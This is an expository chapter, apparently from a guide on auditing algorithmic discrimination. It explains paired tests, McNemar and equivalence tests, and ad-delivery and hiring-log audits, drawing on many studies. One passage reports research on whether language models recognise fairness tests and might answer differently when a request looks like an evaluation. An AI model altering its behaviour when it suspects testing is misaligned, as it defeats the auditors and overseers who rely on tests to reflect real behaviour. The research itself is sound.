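The terms in the square bracket are the noise floors for the two names, so the expected rate of change is their average plus the square of the effect. Because the effect is squared, a small one barely raises the rate. If p is 50% and q is 40%, the name from list b lowers the applicant's chance of a favorable decision by 10 percentage points. Yet the two versions get different decisions 50% of the time, the same rate as two submissions of the résumé with the name from list a.

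### McNemar's test

The direction of the changes is more informative. If the names have no effect, noise is as likely to favour one version as the other, so the discordant pairs (those in which the two versions get different decisions) should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether they do. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

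If the names have no effect, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the test to fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level US jobs and built four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

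GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the applicant with the White name got a "yes", and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name did. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points,

and the statistic is

(510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

This is like tossing a fair coin 1,396 times and getting 953 heads, more than 13 standard deviations above the expected 698.

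GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, gave different answers for 2,803 pairs, twice as many. But these split 1,382 to 1,421, for a gap of only 0.16 points in favour of Black names and a test statistic of 0.5. An auditor who reported only how often a new name changed the decision would have called GPT-oss-120b the more biased of the two models.

Gao and colleagues did not measure a noise floor. They set the temperature to zero and describe the decisions as deterministic, which is doubtful for models on providers' servers. McNemar's test remains valid with noisy answers because noise adds discordant pairs equally in both directions. But noise makes real effects harder to detect, and without a noise floor, nobody can tell how many of the 2,803 changes the names caused.

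The test also treats pairs as independent, although each advert here supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues checked this by resampling whole adverts, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Opposite effects in different occupations can still cancel out, so an auditor who suspects this should plan a separate test for each occupation.

### Before reporting "no bias"

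A test that finds no disparity may be unable to detect one. To check, an auditor can plant a disparity of known size in the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 in their triage rankings and recovered 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. The confidence intervals for the two smallest included zero, so the analysis could miss disparities of those sizes.

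The auditor then has to correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036 for Gao and colleagues' fourteen models. At that threshold, the race gaps for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) are no longer significant. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results the auditor reports as significant.

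Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for testing 36 results. In one lending result, the models rated loan applications with Black names 0.045 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. On its own, this result would look convincing, with a p-value of roughly 0.002. But under the correction, the strongest of 36 results needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or lower unless others are nearly as strong, and this one does not meet that threshold.

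A nonsignificant result is not evidence that the model is unbiased, since a test with only ten résumés would rarely reach significance even if the model were biased. An equivalence test instead assumes that there is a meaningful gap unless the data show otherwise. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, and checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the margin.

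GPT-5.4-mini would pass such a test on race if the margin were set at half a point. Its 95% interval runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of White names, and its 90% interval is narrower. With only 200 pairs, the 90% interval would have extended about 3 points on either side of the estimate, and the auditor could not have ruled out a gap larger than the one in GPT-3.5-turbo.

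The appropriate margin depends on how selective the system is. A 1-percentage-point gap is minor if half of applicants advance. If 5% of one group and 4% of the other advance, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.80, which is the four-fifths threshold.

### Fourteen models with one prompt

Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names, using 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, positive gaps favour White or men's names, and negative gaps favour Black or women's names. Brackets mark gaps whose 95% interval includes zero.

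| Model | "Yes" rate, race test | Race gap (points) | "Yes" rate, sex test | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 91% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | 25% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 57% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 35% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 46% | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | 51% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 45% | (−0.03) |
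| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | 45% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 46% | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | 49% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | 81% | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 53% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 65% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from before 2024, favoured White names. Every later model showed either no clear race gap or one that favoured Black names.

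The size of a gap in points can mislead. The race gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is about as large as the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers, but the model's answer was yes for 91% of applicants, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is about 0.98. The largest gap in the study is between men and women. Claude 3 Haiku's answer was yes for roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, just below four fifths.

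Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction reversed because developers changed how they train models after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and one old model is weak evidence about a generation of models. Age also cannot fully explain the gaps. The two Llama models came out four months apart but have race gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

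In the table, GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although both tests used the same prompt and adverts. The study does not explain this difference. Something other than the names probably changed between the two runs.

### Rating, ranking and recognising the test

Vohra and Ravikiran were following up on the possibility that the format of a question can change the direction of bias, in which case two competent audits of one model could reach opposite conclusions. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked fourteen models to judge requests for charitable aid under different names. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, and Black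 claimants placed about the same as White claimants.

To see whether this happens in areas that regulators watch, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B. They used twelve applications each for jobs, loans and emergency care, and tried 40 different names on each one. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four.

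They found no reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rates at which models shortlisted job applicants with Black and White names differed by only 0.2 points. But the interval for the main test was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the stronger evidence comes from their equivalence tests, which used Lukk's published gaps as margins.

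For ranking job applicants, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions, which is within the margin of 0.067. They disclose that they reached this precision only by adding 600 sets of applications after seeing the original estimate. For rating job applicants, they could rule out a gap of more than 0.084 points. The margin was 0.090, so a slightly stricter one would have changed the conclusion. Their best estimate was that Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, and a small advantage may well be real.

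Much less is certain about ranking in lending and triage. The smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. A gap of 0.232 equals dropping one place in nearly one in four rankings, which could matter in an emergency department. The study also allowed ties, so it cannot show what happens when a system must put equally good applicants in order. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's aid requests on their own five models, both gaps were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

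An applicant's position on the list mattered about as much as any name. Applicants listed first placed 0.11 positions higher, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more. The study rotated names through the positions, so the effect of position did not distort its comparisons between groups. It could distort the results of a product that lists applicants alphabetically, because surnames differ between groups.

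Models may also answer differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described it as such a test in 89% of cases.

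The models gave the same description just as often when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When given the list of options, they also chose the fairness test for 74% of sets that mixed different applications but contained no racial contrast, so offering the answer inflates the apparent rate of recognition. When the researchers hid a racial contrast among four different applications, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. A model's later description also doesn't show that suspicion affected its original answer.

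A side-by-side test with otherwise identical applications is uninformative because the models ranked them all equal, whether they differed in race or in a hobby. Similarly, Lukk found that most models split $10,000 equally among claimants whose requests differed only in the name. When the requests also differed in content, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. An auditor testing rankings should therefore mix applications of different quality and rotate the names among them.

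### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews tested models on decisions about treating pain, where human bias is well documented. American doctors undertreat it in Black and Hispanic patients. The study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of the same model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Young and Matthews used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician wrote for Q-Pain, a public dataset. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them with a name, and the researchers compared each group with White men.

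None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Correcting within each model separately left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in severity ratings among these six was 0.17 points on a 0–10 scale.

The severity ratings support a strong conclusion, because every difference was equivalent to zero within 1 point, and 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were equivalent within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioid decisions is weaker, because the Q-Pain differences in how often models offered an opioid were all equivalent to zero only within a margin of 16 percentage points. On the six original cases, the first four models could have had gaps of about 20 points. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and some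 of their own intervals do not exclude a gap of that size, 11 points.

Part of the reason is that a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a score. Many models also offered an opioid to nearly everybody. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases, White men were offered one at least 95% of the time, which left little room for another group to be offered one more often.

A pilot version of the test would have found no bias in any model. It included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. The researchers removed the rating so that the models had to produce their own.

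Gemma 3 12B gave every other group slightly higher severity ratings than White men, by up to 0.12 points, but almost all of this difference came from one of the two names used for White men. Other groups averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the model would have falsely appeared to favour every other group over them. The researchers did not test this pattern formally or preregister either of their two studies, so they call the analyses exploratory.

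### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their precision more than from how the models behave. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job adverts and found that Qwen3.5 397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model with twelve job applications and found a rating advantage for Black names of 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval that touched zero. Both results point the same way, and the difference in sample size partly explains why only the first study reports a bias.

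The result also depends on the task. Lukk describes a study by Nghiem and colleagues (2024) in which models preferred women's names when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found negligible differences when models answered exam questions in the role of different people, but pronounced ones when they gave salary negotiation advice. Exam questions have right answers, which leaves less room for identity to affect the response.

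In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on emergency calls. They found bias when the severity of the incident was ambiguous, but little when the call made the priority clear. Sex made more difference in Mandarin, and race in English. These results are another reason to include borderline résumés and to test in every language the product handles.

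Explicit labels can produce larger effects than names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used explicit labels and found large penalties for non-White candidates when the job advert used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". In the pain study, the small advantage for Black patients was weaker when only a name signalled race. Tonneau and colleagues' results show that different cues can even produce effects in opposite directions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context to a hiring prompt, such as company details or strict selection criteria, could turn negligible gaps into gaps of up to 12 points.

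The effect of reasoning is less clear. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. In the pain study, reasoning changed the models' overall severity ratings by up to half a point but rarely changed the differences between groups. An audit with reasoning off is therefore a poor guide to bias in a product that uses it.

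### From a bare model to a hiring product

Most of these studies tested a model with a short prompt. A hiring product adds the vendor's instructions, the employer's advert and criteria, software that extracts text from résumés, and usually a rule for turning scores into decisions. Any of these can create or remove a gap.

Even telling a model to be fair has unpredictable effects. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested a fairness instruction on models that estimated salaries in India. The average disparity fell from 46.8% to 34.9% for Sarvam 105B but rose for GLM 5.1.

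The way a provider runs a model can also change its answers. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B in compressed form on their own computer and at higher precision through a commercial service. The service's version recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, but the differences between groups did not change. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no new gap when models returned their decisions through software functions instead of text. An auditor still has to repeat the test to know whether the differences between groups stay the same.

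A strict cut-off can also magnify the effect of a small difference in scores. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the rating advantage for Black names was about 0.04 standard deviations. Suppose a product gives applicants finely graded scores that follow a bell curve, with the same difference between groups. The ratio between the two groups' selection rates is 0.97 if the product advances the top half of applicants, 0.93 if it advances the top 10%, and 0.90 if it advances the top 1%.

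If a paired test on the bare model gives a null result with a narrow confidence interval, a general tendency to score certain names lower is an unlikely source of bias in a product that uses the model in a similar way. Like any paired test, it cannot detect gaps that arise from differences in qualifications. If the test does find a gap, that gap may not affect applicants if the product removes names before scoring.

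The auditor's report should therefore name the model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and give the interval instead of a verdict. For example, it could say, "With these settings, swapping Black and White names changed the rate of advancement by less than half a percentage point in either direction." The employer can check that claim again after the vendor's next update.

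## Testing a live platform without control of its users

An auditor testing whether Facebook shows job advertisements equally to men and women can write the advertisement, but cannot choose who is on Facebook that day or which of those people see it. Researchers work around this limit by running advertisements in pairs. On price-comparison websites, they have more control because they can use fictional customers.

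### Why one advertisement proves little

When somebody opens Facebook, its owner, Meta, runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking advertisements:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is how likely the person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta's software usually chooses the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

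Suppose 60% of the people who see a job advertisement are men. More men may have been online, other advertisers may have bid more for women, or the platform may have predicted that men were more likely to click. Only the last explanation involves a prediction about this particular advertisement. The market alone can have a large effect. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach.

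### Pairing two advertisements

To remove these effects, Ali and colleagues compared advertisements with each other:

1. They built an audience from North Carolina's public voter file. Facebook reports the region and sex of the people an advertisement reaches, but not their race, so they uploaded white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. The region then revealed the race.
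2. They ran several advertisements at the same time, with the same audience, budget and objective.
3. They compared each group's share of the people reached.

Who is online and how competing advertisers bid should affect all the advertisements equally, so a difference in their delivery comes from their content. The test of housing advertisements was also repeated with the regions swapped, so that a regional preference would not be mistaken for a racial one.

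An advertisement about bodybuilding went mostly to men, and one about cosmetics went more than 90% to women. Among job advertisements, those for lumber work reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers up to 85% female, and those for taxi drivers up to 75% Black.

The picture affected who saw the ad more than the text did, and one experiment suggests why. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the "masculine" squares and about 45% men for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not react to pictures they could not see, so the platform must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

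### Similar jobs, different workforces

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this objection by pairing jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers with different gender balances. They advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men according to a British pay report, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller. If the platform considered only qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach the same share of women.

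The researchers ran each pair of ads on three audiences in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine showed a significant skew. It was barely significant, and the researchers describe its direction as the opposite of what they expected. If there were no real skew, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result.

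The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. In one run, the auditors could infer the recipient's sex for 474 views of the Domino's advertisement and 426 views of the Instacart one. Women accounted for 49.2% and 54.5% of these views. The test statistic is

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of views, and p the share of women in both combined. Here Z is 1.6 in size, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. But a run this small can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points, so it could easily miss a real skew of 5. The formula also treats views as independent, although one person may see an advertisement several times.

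Those advertisements used the objective of finding people likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed, but seven of nine were still significant. An employer's choice of objective can therefore add to the skew without being its only source.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the design to colleges. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges can leave graduates with poor financial outcomes, so the concern here is that the platform shows their advertisements to too many Black users. All the colleges in the three pairs offered online degrees and admitted at least about half of applicants. One pair matched Strayer University, where 79% of students are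 Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are.

With neutral pictures, Facebook showed the for-profit college to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. Pictures like those the colleges use increased the skew. Some of the skew may arise because Black users have more relatives who attended the for-profit college, or know its name better. The auditors tried to limit this effect by choosing non-elite colleges and recruiting the audience from states with no special tie to them, but they could not rule it out.

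### When the auditor has to infer race

Few states record race in their voter files. In the other states, an auditor could use BISG to infer people's race and build the ad's audience from those labels. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines this approach. Because the platform reports only totals, the auditor cannot correct for errors in the labels with methods that require each recipient's probability of belonging to a racial group.

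Inferred race labels can have high error rates. In one sample of North Carolina voters, half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. In a hypothetical audience of 10,000, half with each label, suppose the platform shows one advertisement to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of everybody else, and a neutral one to 6.5% of all users. With correct labels, Black users would make up 40% of the first advertisement's recipients and 50% of the second's, a 10-point skew with a Z of 3.6. With the inferred labels, the first advertisement reaches 325 people labelled Black and 372 labelled white. The measured skew falls to 3.4 points and Z to 1.2, so the auditor would fail to detect the skew.

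The correction uses the known error rates to work backwards. If b and w are the first advertisement's delivery rates for Black users and for everybody else, then

2,500b + 2,500w = 325
700b + 4,300w = 372.

The solution is b = 5.2% and w = 7.8%, the true rates. The method then estimates how many recipients of each advertisement were really Black and repeats the significance test with those numbers, giving a Z of about 3.3. In simulations, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed.

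The correction recovers the size of the skew, but the higher Z overstates the evidence. The correction also magnifies chance differences, which the test does not account for. In the example, if the platform had no skew at all, the corrected test would raise a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The paper acknowledges that its method models only the expected error, not its variability. It is safer to report the corrected estimate but test the uncorrected counts, with a larger audience. With 30,000 people, the uncorrected Z would be 2.1.

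The paper also proves that inference error can make a skew look smaller but not larger, assuming that delivery depends on people's actual race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. The car insurance premiums discussed earlier broke a similar assumption, because both the errors and the prices depended on where people lived.

### Testing Meta's correction

These audits helped change the platform. In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the U.S. Department of Justice and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Meta introduced it for housing advertisements in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to jobs and credit later that year.

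The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with its share of all the advertising shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. "Variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men receive 40% of the advertisement's views and women 60%, and each group's share of all the advertising is 50%, the variance is ½(10 + 10) = 10%. The settlement requires a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81%. Meta infers race with BISG.

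When a gap opens, the system raises or lowers the bids for particular users. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race or sex. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used those attributes.

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent test. They placed two copies of each advertisement, for things such as hair products, golf and colleges, and labelled only one as housing to switch the system on. Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

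This comparison is partly circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's target, so the auditors estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. Delivery of those same advertisements would tend to look close to that estimate. Still, the system clearly changed who saw the hair product advertisement. Black users were 60–65% of its audience without the system and 43–44% with it.

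When the auditors labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, Black users made up 55–60% of the audience. The voluntary version therefore seems much weaker, although this test used only one product.

Across all 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. The settlement permits this because its variance measure is based on views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero by sex.

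Advertisers can try to correct a skew themselves by splitting their budget across several campaigns. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency whose Google advertisements for small-business support went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. They replaced the single campaign with several, including ones aimed at each labelled sex, and designed the split to still reach people whose sex Google could not infer. This reduced the skew at a lower cost than stricter targeting. But platforms bar US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by sex, so an employer could not simply copy this approach.

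### Inventing the customers

An auditor can vary a protected attribute directly on a website that asks customers to describe themselves. In 2020, Fabris and colleagues (2021) submitted about 2,000 hypothetical driver profiles to an Italian car insurance comparison site, varying sex and birthplace among other details. Some drivers born in Laos received quotes up to €1,000 higher than otherwise similar drivers born in Milan.

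Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. They randomised the order of the queries and submitted some identical profiles twice to measure the noise floor. Positive gaps mean that the group named first paid more:

| Profiles compared | Cheapest quotes within €5 | Median gap, cheapest quote | Median gap, average of five cheapest |
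|---|---|---|---|
| Identical profiles | 98% | €0 | €0 |
| Women and men | 89% | €0 | €0 |
| Born in Rome and Milan | 25% | €8 | €2 |
| Born in Naples and Milan | 10% | €29 | €113 |
| Born in China and Milan | 10% | €103 | €128 |
| Born in Morocco and Milan | 0% | €125 | €252 |

Noise cannot explain the gaps for drivers born in Morocco, because identical profiles almost always got the same price. The gaps sometimes favored these drivers, and in about one pair in twenty, the cheapest quote for the driver born in Morocco was at least €255 lower than for the driver born in Milan. Sex had a median effect of zero but changed some quotes, even though EU law has barred insurers from using it to set prices since a 2011 court ruling.

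EU law also forbids surcharges based on nationality, but a person born in Morocco may be an Italian citizen, so the birthplace gap does not by itself prove a breach. The audit does not show whether drivers' claims differ by birthplace. As in other paired tests, the averages are not weighted by how common each profile is among real drivers.

### What causes the skew

Paired advertisements measure how an advertisement's content affects who sees it. This is further from the protected attribute than what the insurance test measures, which is the effect of an entry on a form. Paired advertisements cannot show whether the platform responds to a person's sex, past behaviour or predicted interest.

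Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women on a platform follow pages about cars, and the platform shows a car dealership's job advertisement only to those followers. If equal numbers of men and women are online, 75% of the people who see the advertisement will be men, even if the platform has no record of anyone's sex. A platform that used sex directly could produce the same figure. Whether the platform used sex or page follows may not matter much for a disparate impact claim, but an engineer would need to know which input to change.

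Pairing also cancels any bias that the two advertisements share. If a platform showed every job advertisement to an audience that was 60% male, the audiences for the two advertisements would match and the audit would find nothing. Because auditors choose pairs likely to reveal a skew, the results do not show how large the skew is for a typical employer.

### Rules, costs and changing systems

Creating accounts that differ only in their behaviour could help separate these explanations, but it is laborious and most platforms forbid it. The Italian comparison site blocked automated queries even when the auditors rotated their IP addresses, so they collected some quotes by hand and dropped several of the original study's categories.

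Using advertisers' tools causes fewer conflicts with platform rules, but it is expensive and gives incomplete data. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500, and the 2021 job study cost nearly $5,000. LinkedIn matched only about 12% of the names uploaded to it. It also hid the location of small groups of recipients, which left the sex of 31–44% of the audience unknown in the runs the auditors tabulated.

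The results can also go out of date. Court oversight of Meta's system was set to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In October 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta had combined its advertising predictions for all its apps into one model. An auditor should therefore rerun the pairs before assuming that the earlier skews or the effects of the correction still hold.

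## Inferring causes from records of real decisions

An auditor who cannot submit test inputs may still be able to get a log of past decisions. A log covers real applicants, so it includes disparities that arise through qualifications, which paired tests miss. But the applicants' group, schooling and choice of job were not randomly assigned, so a gap between groups in the log can have many causes.

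### One vendor and 156 employers

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained an unusually large log from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The log covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

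Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, and the vendor's researchers had reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact where a group's rate fell below that threshold and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62%), and against Asian applicants at 47 of 883 (5.32%). About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions.

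These figures include a correction for running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the shares are 17.6% and 8.5%. Comparing each group with whichever group did best also widens the gaps a little, because the highest of several noisy rates is usually high partly by chance.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The models recommend 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of the white applicants for each. Both groups then have a pooled rate of 50%, although the models recommend Black applicants for finance jobs at 0.60 times the rate of white applicants.

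In this log, many positions with small gaps probably diluted the positions with large ones. It is less likely that large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Either way, the remedy is to analyse each position separately, which is also how the US guidelines assess adverse impact. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance for bias audits appears to tell auditors to merge data from several employers.

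The ratio has limits even for a single position. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, object to using it as a measure of algorithmic fairness, partly because it is not a legal rule. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate a position but does not settle whether the employer broke the law.

### How the log recorded race

About 40% of the applicants reported their race. The researchers did not infer race for the others and had no names to infer it from. Applicants answered on an exit screen, probably before they knew the result, so their answers should be less distorted than those from a survey sent out after the decisions. Some employers did not let pymetrics ask, so some of the data is missing because of the employer's choice rather than the applicant's.

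The study excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications, and the total is surely too low. The percentages could be too high or too low, since employers that allow the question about race may differ from those that do not.

### Rerunning the models

Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. These people may have chosen jobs that did not suit them. The vendor's models always give the same score to the same gameplay, so the researchers could check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, which produced results for 939 people. Every one of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

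The rerun provides a counterfactual about individuals that is usually impossible to observe, but it varied only where people applied, not their race. To do the same for race, the researchers would have needed the gameplay each person would have produced as a member of another racial group. Editing the race column would not change the models' outputs, because the models do not use it.

The 10.62% therefore counts disparities and does not measure the effect of race. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that "there is no causal evidence in our paper." She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game, for example, measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it differently from someone who never has. The models may also have been trained on employees mostly from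 one group. Researchers cannot use the log to tell these explanations apart, and it contains no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

Stanford HAI's summary states that the tools "increase racial bias", which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Establishing an increase requires a comparison with another process, and the log contains no data on how any other process would have treated the same applicants.

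### Adjusting for too little

Auditors usually investigate the cause of a disparity by comparing people who are alike in other respects, often with a regression. In the running example, the screener's gap is 12 points overall, but 6 points among high-tier applicants and 2 points among low-tier ones. An auditor who had no record of the tier would report the full 12 points as though the applicants were equally qualified. This error is called omitted-variable bias, and it comes from leaving out a factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups.

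Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data and found that recorded risk factors, such as credit scores and debt, explain most of the racial gaps in mortgage denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. To investigate the remaining gap, they used the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. If a system's approvals still differ by race after adjusting for the same risk factors, the system must be using information missing from the researchers' data. They concluded that unrecorded risk factors explain at least part of the remaining gap.

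### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for everything on file can hide a disparity that an auditor ought to find. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* with a simplified version of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case that established disparate impact. In their version, a company promotes only employees with a high-school diploma, although the diploma has little to do with the job.

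Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the company promotes half of the employees with a diploma and none of the others. It then promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. If the auditor adjusts for the diploma, the 20-point gap vanishes, because Black and white employees with diplomas have the same chance of promotion. The regression correctly shows that the company did not use race itself, but it does not detect the policy that the Supreme Court found unlawful, an error called included-variable bias.

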